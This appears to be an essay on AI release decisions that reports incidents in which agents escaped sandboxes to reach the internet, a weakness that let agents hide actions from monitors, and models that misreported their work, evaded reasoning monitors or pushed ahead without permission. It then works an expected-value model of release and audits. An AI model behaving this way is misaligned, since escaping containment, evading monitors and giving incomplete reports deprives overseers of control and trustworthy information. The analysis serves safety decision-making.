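The evidence on whether safeguards fail independently is mixed. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems, and they escaped from their sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models run) and reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it found no route the agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so the monitors still offered some protection after the sandboxes failed. But The Straits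 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. A more capable model is likely to be better at defeating several safeguards at once.

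OpenAI has a governance framework for models covered by the EU's AI Act or California's frontier AI law. It applies the framework's risk assessment to models it has released and, in some cases where a model might evade oversight, to internal use. The July incidents show why the assessment should include internal use. For the software maintainer, the runs in AISI's test counted as use of the model, although nobody had released it in that configuration.

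### Which rule the decisions fit

At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

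Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Her mention of a trade-off suggests a decision based on expected value, while "the bar" suggests a fixed standard. She gave no probability of harm and no estimate of the release's value.

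Expected value can explain the decision even if OpenAI had no great fear of the model. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, so by shelving the successor it gave up only the improvement. Suppose the new model would have been worth 1 more than the old one, and the possible loss was still 100. The break-even probability of that loss then falls from 1/11 to 1/101, or about 1%. A company that already has a good model on the market should therefore accept much less risk in releasing the next one than a company with nothing to sell.

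A rule that known flaws must be repaired would also have stopped GPT-6.1. But OpenAI does not seem to follow such a rule, because it later released GPT-6.2 Astra with flaws it had itself described. In the system card, which thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length, OpenAI acknowledges that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI did make one repair, to the model's refusals, after the model had become easier to trick into harmful answers. Poor reporting to the user was among the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, but it did not prevent the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Perhaps the problem was much smaller in GPT-6.2, or the model was worth more. Either would be a good reason to release it under an expected-value rule, but outsiders can't tell from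 the public statements whether OpenAI relied on one of these reasons or on something else.

OpenAI came closest to following the engineers' rule when it paused training. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, looked for other ways a model could get out, and fixed the weaknesses it found, which it said "required repairs". It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days into the pause. Engineers could locate and patch these weaknesses because they were flaws in ordinary software, but they cannot patch a tendency to deceive in the same way. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without releasing a new version.

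Worst-case thinking appears mostly in decisions about containment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which prevents some kinds of harm however likely the model is to attempt them. AISI now takes a similar view. It had let agents use the internet because it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now advises assuming that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limiting in advance what it could do. This sacrifices much less usefulness than applying a worst-case rule to release, which could prevent anyone from using the model, because tests are still useful without internet access.

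### One release decision in full

None of these organisations has published all the numbers that a release decision needs, so the developer's example has to supply them. The payoffs are as before, and she loses the 100 only if the model causes a serious failure. Let c be her credence that the model has a flaw, and h the probability that a flawed model causes a serious failure before she replaces it. Release is then worth

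$$10-110\,c\,h$$

She starts with a credence of 20% and expects 10,000 independent uses by ordinary customers. A flawed model would fail on one use in 100,000, so h is about 9.5% and release is worth +7.9. The table shows what happens when she changes her assumptions.

| Situation | c | h | Value of release | Best choice without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 9.5% | +7.9 | Release |
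| A flawed model fails on 1 use in 10,000 | 20% | 63% | −3.9 | Withhold |
| The same, but requests come in identical groups of ten | 20% | 9.5% | +7.9 | Release |
| Starting case, plus someone sure to find any flaw | 20% | 100% | −12 | Withhold |
| The same searcher, but a lower credence | 5% | 100% | +4.5 | Release |

A tenfold change in the failure rate reverses the decision. If her evidence is a few thousand tests without a failure, she can't tell which of the two rates is correct.

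Correlation reverses the result again. In the third row, customers send only 1,000 different requests, each of them ten times, and identical requests succeed or fail together. The average correlation over all pairs of uses of a flawed model is only about 0.0009. Correlation helps her here, as it did with the regulator who allowed no failures, because she loses the full 100 at the first failure. If she could fix up to five failures without loss, and lost the 100 only if there were more, grouping would hurt her. At the same failure rate, h would be 0.06% with independent uses and 9.5% with groups of ten. She would still release the model, but the risk from a flawed one would be 160 times as high.

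The searcher makes the failure rate irrelevant. If the developer isn't sure that anyone will search, she should withhold the model once the probability that someone searches successfully is above about 40%.

With a credence of 5%, release is worth at least +4.5 whatever the failure rate, the correlation or the users' intentions, because h can't be more than 100%. For any credence below 1/11, the value of release is positive regardless of these factors. But this depends on the loss stopping at 100. If the loss from a serious failure could reach 1,000, release in the last row would be worth −40.5.

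In the starting case, even a perfect investigation is worth only about 0.1, because a flawed model is almost worth releasing anyway when ordinary users choose the inputs. If the searcher chooses them, the investigation is worth 8. So she should determine who will choose the inputs before she decides how much to spend on an audit.

Suppose the searcher is there, and she can buy audits that catch 60% of flaws and raise a false alarm on 10% of sound models. At a credence of 20%, a single audit is worth nothing, because even a clean result only lowers her credence to 10%, which is still above 1/11, so she withholds the model either way. Two audits with different blind spots are worth about 3.3 together. She needs the second only if the first is clean, which happens 80% of the time, so the pair is worth ordering if each costs up to about 1.8. That figure should include any harm the audit itself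 might do, as when AISI's models targeted strangers on the internet while AISI was investigating them.

At a price of 1 per audit, people who follow quite different rules would all order a first audit: a Bayesian with a credence of 5%, another with a credence of 20%, a worst-case planner with a range of 5% to 20%, and an engineer who wants to find and remove the flaw. If the audit is clean, the first Bayesian releases the model, because her credence has fallen to 2.3% and a second audit would add only about 0.4, less than its price. The other Bayesian and the worst-case planner order a second audit and release the model if that is clean too. The engineer would repair any flaw she finds, but her rule doesn't specify when to stop looking.
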